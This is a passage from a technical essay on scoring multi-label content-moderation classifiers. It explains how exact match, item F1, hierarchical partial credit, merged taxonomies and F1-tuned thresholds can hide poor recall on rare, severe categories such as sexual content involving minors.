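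Inan and colleagues also report precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5. On self-harm prompts, OpenAI's service had a precision of 0.250 and a recall of 0.800. The test set has about 25 such prompts, so these figures imply about 20 hits and 60 false alarms. The same calculation gives about 60 false alarms in each of the other five categories. The most likely explanation is that the researchers used the service's single overall flag for every category. If so, a harmless message wrongly flagged as hateful also lowered the service's precision on self-harm. This made the service look worse, while removing other harmful messages made it look better. Llama Guard answered a separate question about each category, so the two columns of category scores are not really comparable.

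Llama Guard had the opposite problem on OpenAI's test set. Its overall score of 0.847 was close to the 0.856 of OpenAI's own service, but its category scores were lower. Inan and colleagues note that Meta's taxonomy did not separate hate, hateful calls for violence, and violence, and had no specific guidance on sexual content involving minors. When they added category descriptions and two to four examples per category to the model's instructions, the overall score rose to 0.872 and the gaps in the category scores narrowed, so at least part of the weakness came from the definitions.

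A message missed because of a mismatched taxonomy still gets through to the platform, but the cause of the miss affects how to fix it. A missing definition takes an afternoon to write, whereas a classifier that has the right definition and still misses the messages probably needs more training data.

### Scores for whole messages

Another group of scores works through the table of labels row by row, giving each message a mark and then averaging over messages. Exact match is the share of messages whose whole set of labels the classifier predicted correctly. Item-averaged F1 gives each message its own F1 score:

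item F1 = 2 × (labels correctly predicted) / (true labels + predicted labels)

If a message has two true labels, violence and sexual content involving minors, and the classifier predicts only violence, item F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 and exact match is zero. *GMP* also uses coverage, the share of a message's true labels that the classifier found, averaged over unsafe messages. Coverage for this message is 0.50.

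These scores weigh errors differently. Wu and Zhou ask whether one item with three wrong labels is worse than three items with one wrong label each. Exact match counts one failure in the first case and three in the second, while accuracy over all decisions treats the two cases as equal. Neither score depends on which labels were wrong.

The label counts in *GMP* show how far apart the scores can be. Its first task has 980 unsafe items, of which 187 have one label, 681 have two, 96 have three, 13 have four and 3 have five. Suppose a classifier found exactly one correct label in every unsafe item and then stopped. Its scores on those items would be:

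| Score | One correct label per item |
|---|---|
| Any-category recall | 1.00 |
| Item-averaged F1 | 0.71 |
| Coverage | 0.57 |
| Exact match | 0.19 |

Such a classifier might always choose the most common label that applies to a message. It would then miss a rare harm whenever a more common one was also present, and readers could not tell this from an item-averaged F1 of 0.71.

Including harmless messages in the test hides weak categories even more. If a message has no true labels and the classifier predicts none, the formula for item F1 gives 0 / 0. *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) follows the usual convention and counts this as a perfect score. The convention is sensible, but it gives a perfect score to every harmless message the classifier leaves unlabelled, and at least 9,000 of the 10,000 messages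 in the standing example are harmless. Exact match there is at least 98.67%, and it would still be at least 98.64% if the classifier missed every message about minors.

Exact match can be very low in tests with many difficult items. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which models were given several safety policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3% right, and OpenAI's internal model, Safety Reasoner, got 52.2%. On an older moderation test set, both had an F1 of about 83%. The scoring rule probably explains a good part of this gap, but it can't explain all of it because the test sets differ. If a model classified text correctly under each of ten policies 92.6% of the time, and its errors were independent,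 it would get all ten right only 46% of the time.

A low exact match therefore doesn't mean that a model is bad at any particular category. OpenAI gives no breakdown by policy for this test, so the 46.3% could come from small errors spread over all the policies or from one policy that the model nearly always gets wrong. The same goes for the exact match of 0.707 that *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) gives for a language model labelling harmful content. Dembczyński and colleagues concede that exact match can seem overly strict, since it treats an almost correct answer the same as a completely wrong one. They study it because it depends on how labels occur together.

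### Marginal and conditional dependence

Labels can go together in two senses. Two labels are marginally dependent if, over all messages, knowing one changes the probability of the other. They are conditionally dependent if this is still true once the text of the message is known. In symbols, for labels Y₁ and Y₂ and a message x:

marginal independence: P(Y₁, Y₂) = P(Y₁) × P(Y₂)

conditional independence: P(Y₁, Y₂ | x) = P(Y₁ | x) × P(Y₂ | x)

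Moderation labels are often marginally dependent, and taxonomies sometimes create the dependence. *Lost in Localization* (2025) finds that the strongest overlap in RabakBench, a multilingual safety test, is between physical violence and the more severe of two levels of hate. That level is defined as involving harm or violence against protected groups. Self-harm and the milder level of hate mostly appear without other labels.

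Two labels can be conditionally dependent given the text only if the text leaves some doubt about what the message means. If the text settles both labels, knowing one adds no information about the other. But suppose someone writes "tonight we finish what we started". The writer may be talking about a video game, threatening a rival, or announcing a terrorist attack. Learning that the message was a real threat would make terrorism more likely, although the text hasn't changed.

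Neither marginal nor conditional dependence implies the other. Dembczyński and colleagues give an example with two labels and one yes-or-no feature. The labels always agree when the feature is absent and always differ when it is present. If you know the feature, one label determines the other, yet over the whole dataset the two look independent. A table of how often labels occur together, like the one for RabakBench, is therefore evidence only about marginal dependence.

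### The best guess depends on the score

When labels are conditionally dependent, the best answer for a message can depend on which score is used. Suppose a classifier's probability estimates for the message above are exactly right: a 0.4 chance of no harm, a 0.3 chance of violence alone and a 0.3 chance of violence together with terrorism, the rarer harm. The table shows the expected scores for each answer.

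| Answer | Exact match | Accuracy per decision | Item-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Violence | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Violence and terrorism | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The message is harmful with probability 0.6, but that probability is split between two sets of labels, each less likely than "safe". The best answer for exact match is therefore "safe".

To maximize accuracy per decision, the classifier should consider each category separately. It should flag violence, which has a probability of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, but not terrorism, which has a probability of 0.3. Expected item-averaged F1 is the same whether or not the classifier adds terrorism.

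So flagging terrorism would not improve the classifier's expected score on either exact match or accuracy per decision, even though the label has a 0.3 chance of being correct. Leaving it out would be the wrong decision for most platforms. Flagging terrorism has a 0.7 chance of being a false alarm, and not flagging it has a 0.3 chance of being a miss, so the flag is worthwhile whenever a miss is more than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm.

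Dembczyński and colleagues prove that the same answer is best for both exact match and accuracy per decision if the labels are conditionally independent or if the most likely set of labels has a probability of at least 0.5. The example meets neither condition. If violence and terrorism were independent, they would occur together with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, but the actual probability is 0.30. The most likely set has a probability of only 0.4. Clear messages usually meet the second condition, so the two measures conflict mainly on ambiguous messages.

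In the worst case, a classifier that is optimal for accuracy per decision falls short of the best possible exact match by almost 0.5. A classifier that is optimal for exact match can fall short of the best possible accuracy per decision by nearly (m − 2) / (m + 2), where m is the number of categories and is greater than three. With thirteen categories, that is 0.73. These limits cover all possible label probabilities, and real messages are unlikely to come near them. But a developer who selects models by exact match should still expect to somewhat favor models that call ambiguous messages safe.

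### Does the common label hide the rare one?

Low recall for a rare category can have different causes. To help tell them apart, a tester can split the category's positives into messages that carry only the rare label and messages that also carry a common one, then compare recall between the two groups.

Suppose 8 of the 20 messages about minors in the running example have no other label, and the other 12 are also labeled violent. The classifier finds 4 of the 20. If all 4 are among the 8 single-label messages, recall is 0.50 for those messages and zero for the violent ones. The classifier can recognize the harm to some extent, but detecting violence apparently keeps it from also assigning the minors label. If all 4 are among the 12 violent messages, recall is 0.33 for those messages and zero for the single-label ones. The classifier may have learned to infer the minors label from violent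 language, and it would miss a calm, friendly message that sexualizes a child.

The second pattern can be a side effect of a useful technique. Dembczyński and colleagues explain that a learning method can use marginal dependence between labels to improve its predictions, especially when there is little training data, as is usual for a rare category. Such a method can raise the category's recall on a test set where the labels usually occur together, without raising recall on messages where the rare harm appears alone.

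An any-category score is least informative about the first pattern. When the classifier flags all 12 violent messages as violence but misses the sexual content in every one, their any-category recall is still 1.00.

The first pattern has a plausible mechanism in guard models that write out their labels. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examined the probabilities that versions of Meta's Llama 3 gave to each label as they listed several. At each step, the models tended to put nearly all the probability on one label and almost none on the rest, including the labels they wrote next. On tweets labelled for eleven emotions, the second most probable label at the first step was not the next one written in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. Labels in second place were also less accurate than those in first place.

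This makes it hard to detect a rare label by lowering its threshold. If a model gives violence a probability of 0.99 at the first step, the rare harm's probability may be close to zero, even if the model would have listed it second. Ma and colleagues found that fine-tuning concentrated the probability even more. A much smaller BERT model also did better than a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Its item-averaged F1 was 0.64 against Llama's 0.58 on a set of Reddit comments labelled for emotions, and 0.82 against 0.69 on a set labelled for moral values.

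They also found that the share of answers with several labels roughly followed the share of such examples in the prompt. Training examples could have a similar effect on guard models. In the Llama Guard dataset, the counts for the six categories and for safe prompts add up to the total of 13,997, so each prompt seems to have had only one label. The model could list several categories but had few or no examples of when to do so.

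None of the datasets in this experiment covered harm categories, and emotion labels are more subjective than most labels for prohibited content. The finding is a reason to run the comparison on guard models, but it may not hold for them.

*Koa-decision* (2026) removes the dependence on label order by having the model score all the labels in one step instead of writing them in sequence. The model is trained to spread its probability over every label that applies, but the probabilities still have to add up to 1. If a message clearly has two labels, each can get 0.50, and if it clearly has three, each can get 0.33. A fixed threshold of 0.4 would then flag both labels on the first message but none on the second. Separate yes-or-no outputs for each category, as in OpenAI's moderation models, don't have this limitation.

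*GMP*, which tested more than 20 language models released by 2025, gives the most direct evidence on actual moderation categories. It concludes that models flag frequent violations and overlook rarer ones in the same item. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, had a micro-F1 of 0.79 and a macro-F1 of 0.54. Coverage was 0.86 for DeepSeek-v3.1 and 0.64 for Kimi K2, which is not far above the 0.57 of a classifier that finds only one label per item. DeepSeek-v3.1's coverage fell to 0.63 when it reasoned at length before answering. Adding two worked examples to the prompt barely changed the average F1 scores of six models.

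DeepSeek-v3.1 may have scored higher because it was one of three models whose votes supplied many of the correct labels. Labels also probably overlap more in these items than in ordinary traffic. A language model created many of the items by merging simpler texts, and 81% of the unsafe items have two or more labels, compared with about 35% in GuardZoo.

The gap between micro-F1 and macro-F1 is consistent with common harms hiding rare ones, but it would also appear if models were bad at recognizing drug abuse regardless of what else was in the text. Coverage is ambiguous in the same way. Only comparing labels that appear alone with those that appear alongside others could distinguish the two explanations, and GMP's test set is poorly suited to that comparison because it was built around overlap. Of the 1,904 labels on its unsafe items, 187 (about 10%) appear alone. Drug abuse has 34 positives,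 so at that rate only three or four would have no other label.

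## Does partial credit in a hierarchy reward serious confusions?

Hierarchical scores fall between any-category scores and ordinary F1, because a wrong category earns partial credit if it shares a parent with the true one. Partial credit makes sense when two categories are hard to tell apart and call for the same response. But adult sexual content and sexual content involving minors often share a parent, so a classifier that confuses them can score almost as high as one that doesn't.

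### Why near misses get credit

Many guard models use hierarchical taxonomies. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes one with nine broad risk dimensions and 28 categories, and *SingGuard* (2026) one with eight dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 specific risk types. In such a taxonomy, "sexual content" might be a broad category with two subcategories, "adult" and "involving minors".

Ordinary F1 ignores the hierarchy. *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* (Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a classifier that files progressive rock under alternative rock. That is a smaller mistake than filing music under food, but F1 penalizes both equally.

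In *Functional Annotation of Genes Using Hierarchical Text Categorization*, Kiritchenko, Matwin and Famili wanted a score that makes this distinction. They were sorting biomedical articles by the gene functions they describe, using hierarchies of up to 12 levels. They required the score to give credit for partly correct answers, give less credit to answers further from the truth, and penalize errors near the top of the hierarchy more than errors near the bottom.

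The last requirement causes trouble in safety testing because it assumes that confusing two categories matters less the lower in the tree they separate. This is plausible for genes and rock music. In a safety taxonomy, sexual content involving adults and sexual content involving minors separate low in the tree, yet that distinction can decide whether a company reports a user to the authorities.

### How hierarchical F1 works

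Kiritchenko and colleagues add each label's ancestors to both the true and the predicted labels. They leave out the root of the tree, since every item belongs to it. They then compare the enlarged sets:

hierarchical precision = Σ|true ∩ predicted| / Σ|predicted|

hierarchical recall = Σ|true ∩ predicted| / Σ|true|

Here |true ∩ predicted| is the number of labels that the two sets share, and Σ sums over all items. Hierarchical F1 is the harmonic mean of hierarchical precision and recall. HiClass, a software library for hierarchical classification, uses the same formulas.

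Suppose a test set contains the 20 messages about minors from the running example and 580 messages with adult sexual content, and a classifier labels all 600 as adult. For each adult message, the true and predicted sets are both {sexual content, adult}, so they share two labels. For each message about minors, the true set is {sexual content, involving minors} and the predicted set is {sexual content, adult}, so they share one. This gives 580 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 1,180 shared labels, out of 1,200 true and 1,200 predicted. Hierarchical precision, recall and F1 are all 1,180 / 1,200 = 0.983, although recall for sexual content involving minors is zero.

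A more cautious classifier finds all 20 messages about minors but also puts 40 adult messages in that category. Its hierarchical F1 is only 0.967, because it makes 40 confusions instead of 20 and each one counts the same. A developer who selected models by hierarchical F1 would therefore choose the other classifier, which finds none of the messages about minors.

### Deeper trees give more credit

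The credit for a confusion also depends on how many levels the taxonomy has. Suppose its designers add a level, such as "explicit sexual content", between "sexual content" and the two lowest categories. When the classifier labels a message about minors as adult, the predicted and correct labels now match at two of three levels instead of one of two, so the classifier's score rises even though its answers haven't changed.

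| Levels below the root | Credit for one confusion | Hierarchical F1 for the 600 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.967 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.983 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.989 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.992 |

In a taxonomy with d levels, confusing two bottom-level categories that share a parent earns a credit of (d − 1) / d. Some testers, including Kosmopoulos and colleagues in their examples, also count the root. This has the same effect as adding a level, so the credit in a two-level tree rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Hierarchical F1 scores from two taxonomies are therefore hard to compare, even if the classifiers make the same mistakes.

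Improvements at the upper levels can also raise a classifier's score a lot. On a set of articles with 1,025 gene functions, Kiritchenko and colleagues raised hierarchical F1 from 15.1 to 59.3 out of 100 by adding ancestors to the training labels. They explain that this gives the classifier more training data for high-level categories, which their measure favours. A safety classifier could similarly get better at recognizing sexual content in general without getting better at recognizing that a message involves a child.

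Developers can also tune a classifier's answers to the score. Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025), in *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, derive the answers that maximize hierarchical F scores, given a classifier's probabilities. A small calculation shows how this could affect a rare label. Suppose a message is certainly sexual, and the probability that it involves a minor is p. With two levels and F1 computed separately for each message, answering "adult" scores 1 − p/2 on average, while answering both "adult" and "minor" scores 0.80 either way. The answer with the highest expected score therefore leaves out "minor" unless p is above 0.40. Without the hierarchy, the two answers score 1 − p and 0.67, and the cutoff is 0.33. With the hierarchy, the cutoff approaches 0.50 as the tree gets deeper, so partial credit somewhat increases the incentive to leave a possible case of child abuse unflagged.

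### Other ways to give partial credit

The table scores the two classifiers above with several alternatives that researchers have proposed, using the two-level tree. Higher scores are better, except for path distance.

| Measure | One confusion | Labels all 600 as adult | Finds all 20, with 40 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 on the lowest level | 0 | 0.967 | 0.933 |
| Hierarchical F1 | 0.50 | 0.983 | 0.967 |
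| Path distance, mean per message | 2 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| Lowest-common-ancestor F1, mean per message | 0.50 | 0.983 | 0.967 |
| Information-based measure, mean per message | −4.96 | −0.118 | −0.123 |
| Semantic F1 with similarity 0.5, mean per message | 0.50 | 0.983 | 0.967 |
| Semantic F1 with similarity 0.5, macro-average | – | 0.496 | 0.891 |

Only the macro-average in the last row prefers the classifier that finds the messages about minors.

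A path-based measure counts the steps in the tree between the true category and the predicted one. The distance between sexual content involving adults and sexual content involving minors is two steps, one up to "sexual content" and one down, however deep the tree is. Kosmopoulos and colleagues cite versions that give less weight to steps near the bottom of the tree, which makes the penalty for confusing the two even smaller.

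A tester could do the opposite and give the step to "involving minors" a weight of 10, so that each confusion gets a penalty of 11. But the path has the same length in both directions, so a miss and a false alarm get the same penalty. Labelling all 600 messages as adult would get a total penalty of 220, and the cautious classifier's 40 false alarms would get 440. Weights on the tree can make a category more important, but not make a miss worse than a false alarm. The general framework in Kosmopoulos and colleagues' paper does allow a separate penalty for every pair of true and predicted categories, but a tester who set those penalties by severity would no longer be taking them from the tree.

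**Lowest common ancestor.** Kosmopoulos and colleagues propose a measure that leaves out everything above the lowest category that the true and predicted labels share. In this example, that category is "sexual content", and the confusion earns 0.50 at any depth. This fixes the inflation in deeper trees, but the measure still gives all confusions between siblings the same score and does not account for severity.

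Another variant in their review, from a 2001 paper by Ipeirotis and colleagues, adds each label's descendants instead of its ancestors. Neither "adult" nor "involving minors" has descendants here, so the two sets have no labels in common and the confusion scores zero. If the classifier outputs only "sexual content", its enlarged set includes "involving minors" and it scores 0.50. Kosmopoulos and colleagues point out that this variant gives the maximum penalty even when several of the predicted label's ancestors are correct. That is an advantage for this confusion, because a classifier that doesn't specify age scores higher than one that wrongly outputs "adult".

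**Information content.** Amigó and Delgado (2022), in *Evaluating Extreme Hierarchical Multi-label Classification*, give rare categories more weight. A category's information content is −log₂ of its share of the labelled items, including items in its subcategories. When each item has one true and one predicted label, the score is

3 × IC(lowest shared ancestor) − IC(true) − IC(predicted)

In the 600-message test, "sexual content" covers every message, so its information content is 0, compared with 0.05 for "adult" and 4.91 for "involving minors". Confusing the last two therefore scores −4.96, while a correct answer on a message about minors scores +4.91. The classifier that labels everything as adult averages −0.118, against 0.211 for a perfect classifier. Its failure is much easier to see from that average than from a score of 0.983.

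This result depends on what else is in the test. If sexual content made up less than about 3.2% of all labelled items, the shared parent would be rare enough to give the confusion a positive score.

Amigó and Delgado also tested the measures on invented data with 700 categories. They made two copies of the correct labels, then removed labels at random from the first and from randomly chosen categories in the second. The second method did more damage to rare categories. Their measure ranked the first copy higher in every trial, while hierarchical F1 did so in 46.6% of trials, which is close to chance.

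However, rarity is a poor substitute for severity. In Markov and colleagues' traffic sample, hate was rarer than sexual content involving minors, so an information-based score would give hate more weight. The measure also treats misses and false alarms alike, which is why the cautious classifier still scores slightly lower in the table.

**Semantic F1.** *Semantic F1 Scores* (Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tree with a matrix of similarities, from 0 to 1, between every pair of labels. Semantic precision is the average similarity between each predicted label and the closest true one. Semantic recall is the average similarity between each true label and the closest predicted one. Semantic F1 is their harmonic mean. If a message has one true label and one predicted label, its score is the similarity between them. If every similarity between different labels is zero, the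 result is ordinary F1.

A tester can easily build severity into this measure by setting the similarity between "adult" and "involving minors" to 0 and leaving it at 0.5 for two kinds of insult. But filling in the matrix automatically can give very different values. Chochlakis and colleagues suggest converting a distance d in a tree to 1 / (1 + d), which gives siblings a similarity of 0.33. They also describe using embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and rescaling their similarities from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. If the embeddings of the two labels had a similarity of 0.8, confusing them would receive 0.90 credit, and the classifier that labels all 600 messages as adult would score 0.997.

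Chochlakis and colleagues warn that partial credit can reward serious confusions. "Doctor" and "patient" have similar embeddings because the words often occur together, but confusing them in a medical task shouldn't earn much credit. Descriptions of adult and child sexual content probably share a lot of vocabulary too.

The macro-average of Semantic F1 shows the failure in the table because a category that the classifier never predicts gets no true positives, however similar it is to other categories. But the average can hide the failure if the classifier applies the label to the wrong messages. Suppose it misses all 20 messages about minors and puts 20 adult messages in that category. With a similarity of 0.5, the false flags count as 10 true positives and 10 false positives, and the misses count as 10 false negatives. Semantic F1 for sexual content involving minors is then 20 / (20 + 10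 + 10) = 0.50, even though the classifier found none of it.

### When the rare category disappears

Merging categories has the same effect as giving full credit for confusing them. If a taxonomy has only one "sexual content" category, the classifier that labelled all 600 messages as adult scores 1.000. The category prompt in *FlexGuard* (2026) has one sexual category that covers both adult content and content related to minors. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset for moderating images and text, used 55 subcategories to find varied examples but released harm labels only for their 15 parent categories.

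Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, explain why developers merge categories. They trained small classifiers to reproduce the judgments of Llama Guard 3, so that a safety filter could run on ordinary processors. They started from the 12 hazards in AILuminate, a public safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and combined them into seven categories:

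| Merged category | What it combines |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violence; weapons, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones |
| Hate and defamation | Hate speech; defamation of real people |
| Sexual content | Explicit content; sexual crimes; child sexual abuse |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-injury |
| Sensitive information | Privacy; intellectual property; confidential company information |
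| Harmful advice | Specialized advice, such as medical or legal; other harm in the form of advice |
| Illicit acts | Nonviolent crime |

They give two reasons. Public training data were too thin to support separate categories for some hazards, such as child sexual abuse and weapons. Other hazards shared features that a classifier could detect together.

The first reason is serious because a classifier with very few examples of child sexual abuse may recognize almost none of it as a separate category, whereas merging the categories lets it learn from all the sexual content in the training data. If the filter only blocks messages, the merged version may well protect people better. Even self-harm, which Cruz Filho and colleagues kept separate, had only about 1,300 examples in a corpus of roughly 97,000 prompts.

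Nobody can recover the original hazard from the classifier's answer. Cruz Filho and colleagues call the conversion back to the AILuminate hazards "lossy". Under their taxonomy, child sexual abuse material should always be flagged at maximum severity, but the classifier has a single output for all sexual content, so it can't show which messages contain such material. A platform would need another tool to give this material its own threshold or send it to a separate team. The same is true of instructions for building a biological weapon, which share an output with instructions for a violent assault.

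The merged score for sexual content doesn't show how well a classifier detects child sexual abuse either, although sexual content was among the better-scoring categories in this study. One of the study's test sets has 300 prompts in that category and 100 in each of two categories that cover a single hazard, so probably about 100 of the 300 concern child sexual abuse. If a classifier found 240 of the 300, its recall for the whole category would be 0.80, but its recall for child sexual abuse could be anywhere from 0.40, if all 60 misses were in that group, to 1.00, if none were.

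Testers could narrow this down without retraining the classifier. The test prompts come from a benchmark with separate hazard codes, so testers can count how many prompts about child sexual abuse the classifier flagged as sexual content. That count would show whether the classifier blocks them, but not whether it can tell them from other sexual content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another guard model, favours detailed taxonomies partly because separate scores for subcategories show where a guard fails. It also acknowledges that finer taxonomies bring their own risks.

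### When partial credit is fair

Partial credit is easiest to defend when people can't agree on the boundary between two categories. Cruz Filho and colleagues found that their models often labelled harmful advice as an illicit act, because the models detected the act but missed that the text was framed as advice. The researchers blame the category's definition more than the models. Counting these answers as complete failures would exaggerate the problem.

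In that study, however, partial credit would have changed little, because most of the missed harmful prompts were not flagged. A "safe" answer shares no category with the correct label, so it gets no partial credit. The study couldn't measure how often classifiers confuse child sexual abuse with adult content, because both had the same label.

Sometimes the broad category is the correct answer. In *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023) built a taxonomy of 36 warnings for fan fiction, 29 specific and seven broad. The broad warnings cover harms that fit none of the specific ones. Bullying, for example, falls under the broad warning for discrimination. Wiegmann and colleagues found the specific warnings more useful but harder to assign, and their models did poorly on rare ones. A hierarchical score can show that a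 model recognized discrimination even when it failed to identify the type.

Chochlakis and colleagues have the best evidence that partial credit can measure something useful. They had six language models label the emotions in conversations where one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, then used the labels to predict whether the persuasion succeeded. With one of two sets of emotion labels, the models' macro-averaged Semantic F1 on a separate emotion test correlated almost perfectly with how useful their labels were for this prediction, while ordinary macro-F1 showed no such relationship. Six models are a small sample, but the result fits the argument that similar labels often lead to similar decisions.

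That argument fails for adult content and content involving minors, because they call for different responses. It might be better to put sexual content involving minors in its own top-level branch, perhaps under child safety. Confusing the two would then earn no credit, while other near misses would keep their partial credit. Hierarchical F1 for the 600 messages would fall to 0.967, which is still a high score for a classifier that finds none of the messages about minors.

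A hierarchical score is therefore safe to publish only with the recall and number of positives for each lowest-level category. For the classifier that labels everything as adult, a tester would report a hierarchical F1 of 0.983, a recall of 1.00 for adult content (580 messages) and a recall of 0.00 for content involving minors (20 messages). This requires lowest-level labels in the test set, so a developer who merges categories for training should still keep them separate in the test data.

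## How do thresholds chosen for an overall score affect rare categories?

The comparisons so far took each classifier's flags as given, but those flags depend on thresholds, which people often choose by trying many values and keeping the ones with the highest overall score. If that score is micro-F1, the threshold for a rare category can end up too high to catch uncertain cases, while macro-F1 can lead to a threshold so low that the classifier flags nearly everything as that category.

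### Half the best F1

Lipton and colleagues proved that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. Probabilities are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that 30% of the messages given a probability of 0.3 belong to the category.

The formula F1 = 2TP / (positives + flags) shows why. Suppose a developer considers flagging one more message, which belongs to the category with probability p. The flag adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, because the number of positives doesn't change. F1 therefore rises if 2p is greater than the current F1, which means p is greater than F1 / 2. When no such messages are left to flag, F1 is at its maximum and the cutoff is half that maximum.

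The best threshold for F1 is half the highest achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5. It also depends on the other messages in the test. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a message with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the batch, the message is flagged. If all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the message would need a probability above 0.33. Adding blatant examples to a test set can therefore raise a category's threshold and remove the flags from borderline messages that haven't changed.

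### Two thresholds for the same category

The table applies the rule to the running example, assuming its scores are the best attainable. The last column uses the threshold t for sexual content involving minors to calculate how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, which is (1 − t) / t.

| Score to maximize | Hate | Violence | Sexual content involving minors | False alarms per miss avoided |
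|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 (0.933) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.1 |
| Each category's own F1 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 5.3 |

Tuning for micro-F1 puts the same threshold on every category, so a message with a 0.3 probability of involving minors is never flagged. Tuning each category's threshold for its own F1, which also maximizes macro-F1, would get that message flagged.

The difference can be large. Suppose the micro-F1 threshold produces the classifier's 5 flags for this category, and the classifier gives another 30 messages a probability of 0.3 for it. About 9 of them involve minors. Flagging all 30 would raise the category's recall from 0.20 to 0.65 and its F1 from 0.32 to 0.47, but would lower micro-F1 from 0.933 to 0.928. A developer who tuned for micro-F1 would therefore not flag any of the 30.

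Neither threshold accounts for how much harm a miss does. If a platform considers a missed message about a minor 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/51, or about 0.02. The 0.16 in the table is low only because the classifier is bad at this category. If the classifier improved, tuning for F1 would raise the threshold towards 0.5, even though a miss would be just as harmful.

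### When flagging everything gives the best score

Now suppose the classifier cannot distinguish sexual content involving minors from other messages and gives all 10,000 messages the same probability, 0.002. Flagging every message finds all 20 positives but produces 9,980 false positives, for an F1 of 40 / 10,020 = 0.004. Flagging nothing gives an F1 of zero. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a classifier has no information about a category, flagging everything maximizes its expected F1 at any prevalence above zero.

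With hate and violence unchanged, flagging everything as the rare category raises macro-F1 from 0.617 to 0.618 but lowers micro-F1 from 0.931 to 0.157. A developer tuning for macro-F1 would therefore flag everything, which makes the filter unusable, while one tuning for micro-F1 would switch the category off and miss everything in it. Neither overall score makes the underlying problem obvious.

Lipton and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a classifier to assign 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles. They had compressed the data to save computing time, which can erase the signal from very rare words. The thresholds tuned for micro-F1 caused no obvious trouble. With those tuned for macro-F1, the classifier assigned several very rare terms to more than a third of the test articles. One of these terms, "Platypus", had a best F1 of about 0.0005 and a threshold of about 0.0002.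 The classifier assigned it to 980 articles, almost as many as "Adult" (1,063), which had an F1 of 0.70.

Nobody would deploy a classifier that did only this one task so badly, but a macro-average over thousands of terms concealed the failure. A similar failure would be easier to spot in a guard model with a dozen categories, and the many false flags would soon annoy its users. The micro-F1 failure is probably more dangerous in practice, because missing flags are harder to notice than false ones.

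### Tuning on a handful of positives

Developers usually choose thresholds by testing candidates on a validation set, a batch of labelled messages kept apart from the training data. With few positives, chance can determine which threshold scores best. If the same uninformative classifier gives random scores, then more often than not at least one of the 20 positives will land among the 480 highest scores, and a cutoff just below it will beat flagging everything. The developer then has a high threshold that looks better than it is. Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a million items each. For rare labels, the chosen threshold usually flagged only a small fraction of items, although flagging everything was optimal.

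*On the Thresholding Strategy for Infrequent Labels in Multi-label Classification* (Lin and Lin, 2023) describes the opposite error. In one validation set, a label had two positives, and the threshold with the highest F1 caught one of them but also produced 1,419 false alarms. F1 is zero when no positives are caught, so any threshold that catches a positive scores higher than one that catches none, regardless of how many false alarms each produces.

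Their remedy is to add constants a and b to the formula while tuning:

smoothed F1 = (a + 2TP) / (b + 2TP + FP + FN)

With the constants a and b both set to 1, the threshold with 1,419 false alarms scores 3/1,423, or 0.002, and flagging nothing scores 1/3. On six text and network datasets, choosing the constants jointly for all labels gave a macro-F1 better than or close to that of ordinary per-label tuning, but it lowered micro-F1 on some datasets. Tuning for the sum of micro-F1 and macro-F1 was a compromise that took less computation and did reasonably well on both.

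Smoothing makes sense for topic labels, but in this example it avoids the false alarms by missing both positives. If the label were sexual content involving minors, the developer would need more positive examples or a better classifier before any threshold would be acceptable.

Separate thresholds can still help a lot. Oguntade (2026), in *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal*, tuned one for each of five kinds of target in polarizing social media posts, such as political or religious groups. Macro-F1 rose from 0.132 to 0.556 for one model on Swahili posts, and from 0.245 to 0.464 for another on English posts. These gains are probably overstated, because Oguntade measured them on the same validation data used to choose the thresholds. The official test scores were 0.498 in Swahili and 0.341 in English. Oguntade attributes the drop to differences between the datasets, but overfitted thresholds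 could also have contributed, since the rarest English category had only 72 examples.

### Why a score without thresholds doesn't settle the matter

Some testers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

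The area under the ROC curve can be near 1 even if most flags for a rare category are wrong. If the classifier found 18 of the 20 messages about minors and wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages, its precision would be only 0.15, but the area could be as high as 0.999.

The ROC area also doesn't measure how well the classifier works at the threshold in use. If all 20 messages about minors scored 0.3 for that category and every other message scored 0.1, the ranking would be perfect, so the ROC area and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, would both be 1. But with a threshold of 0.47, the classifier would find none of the 20.

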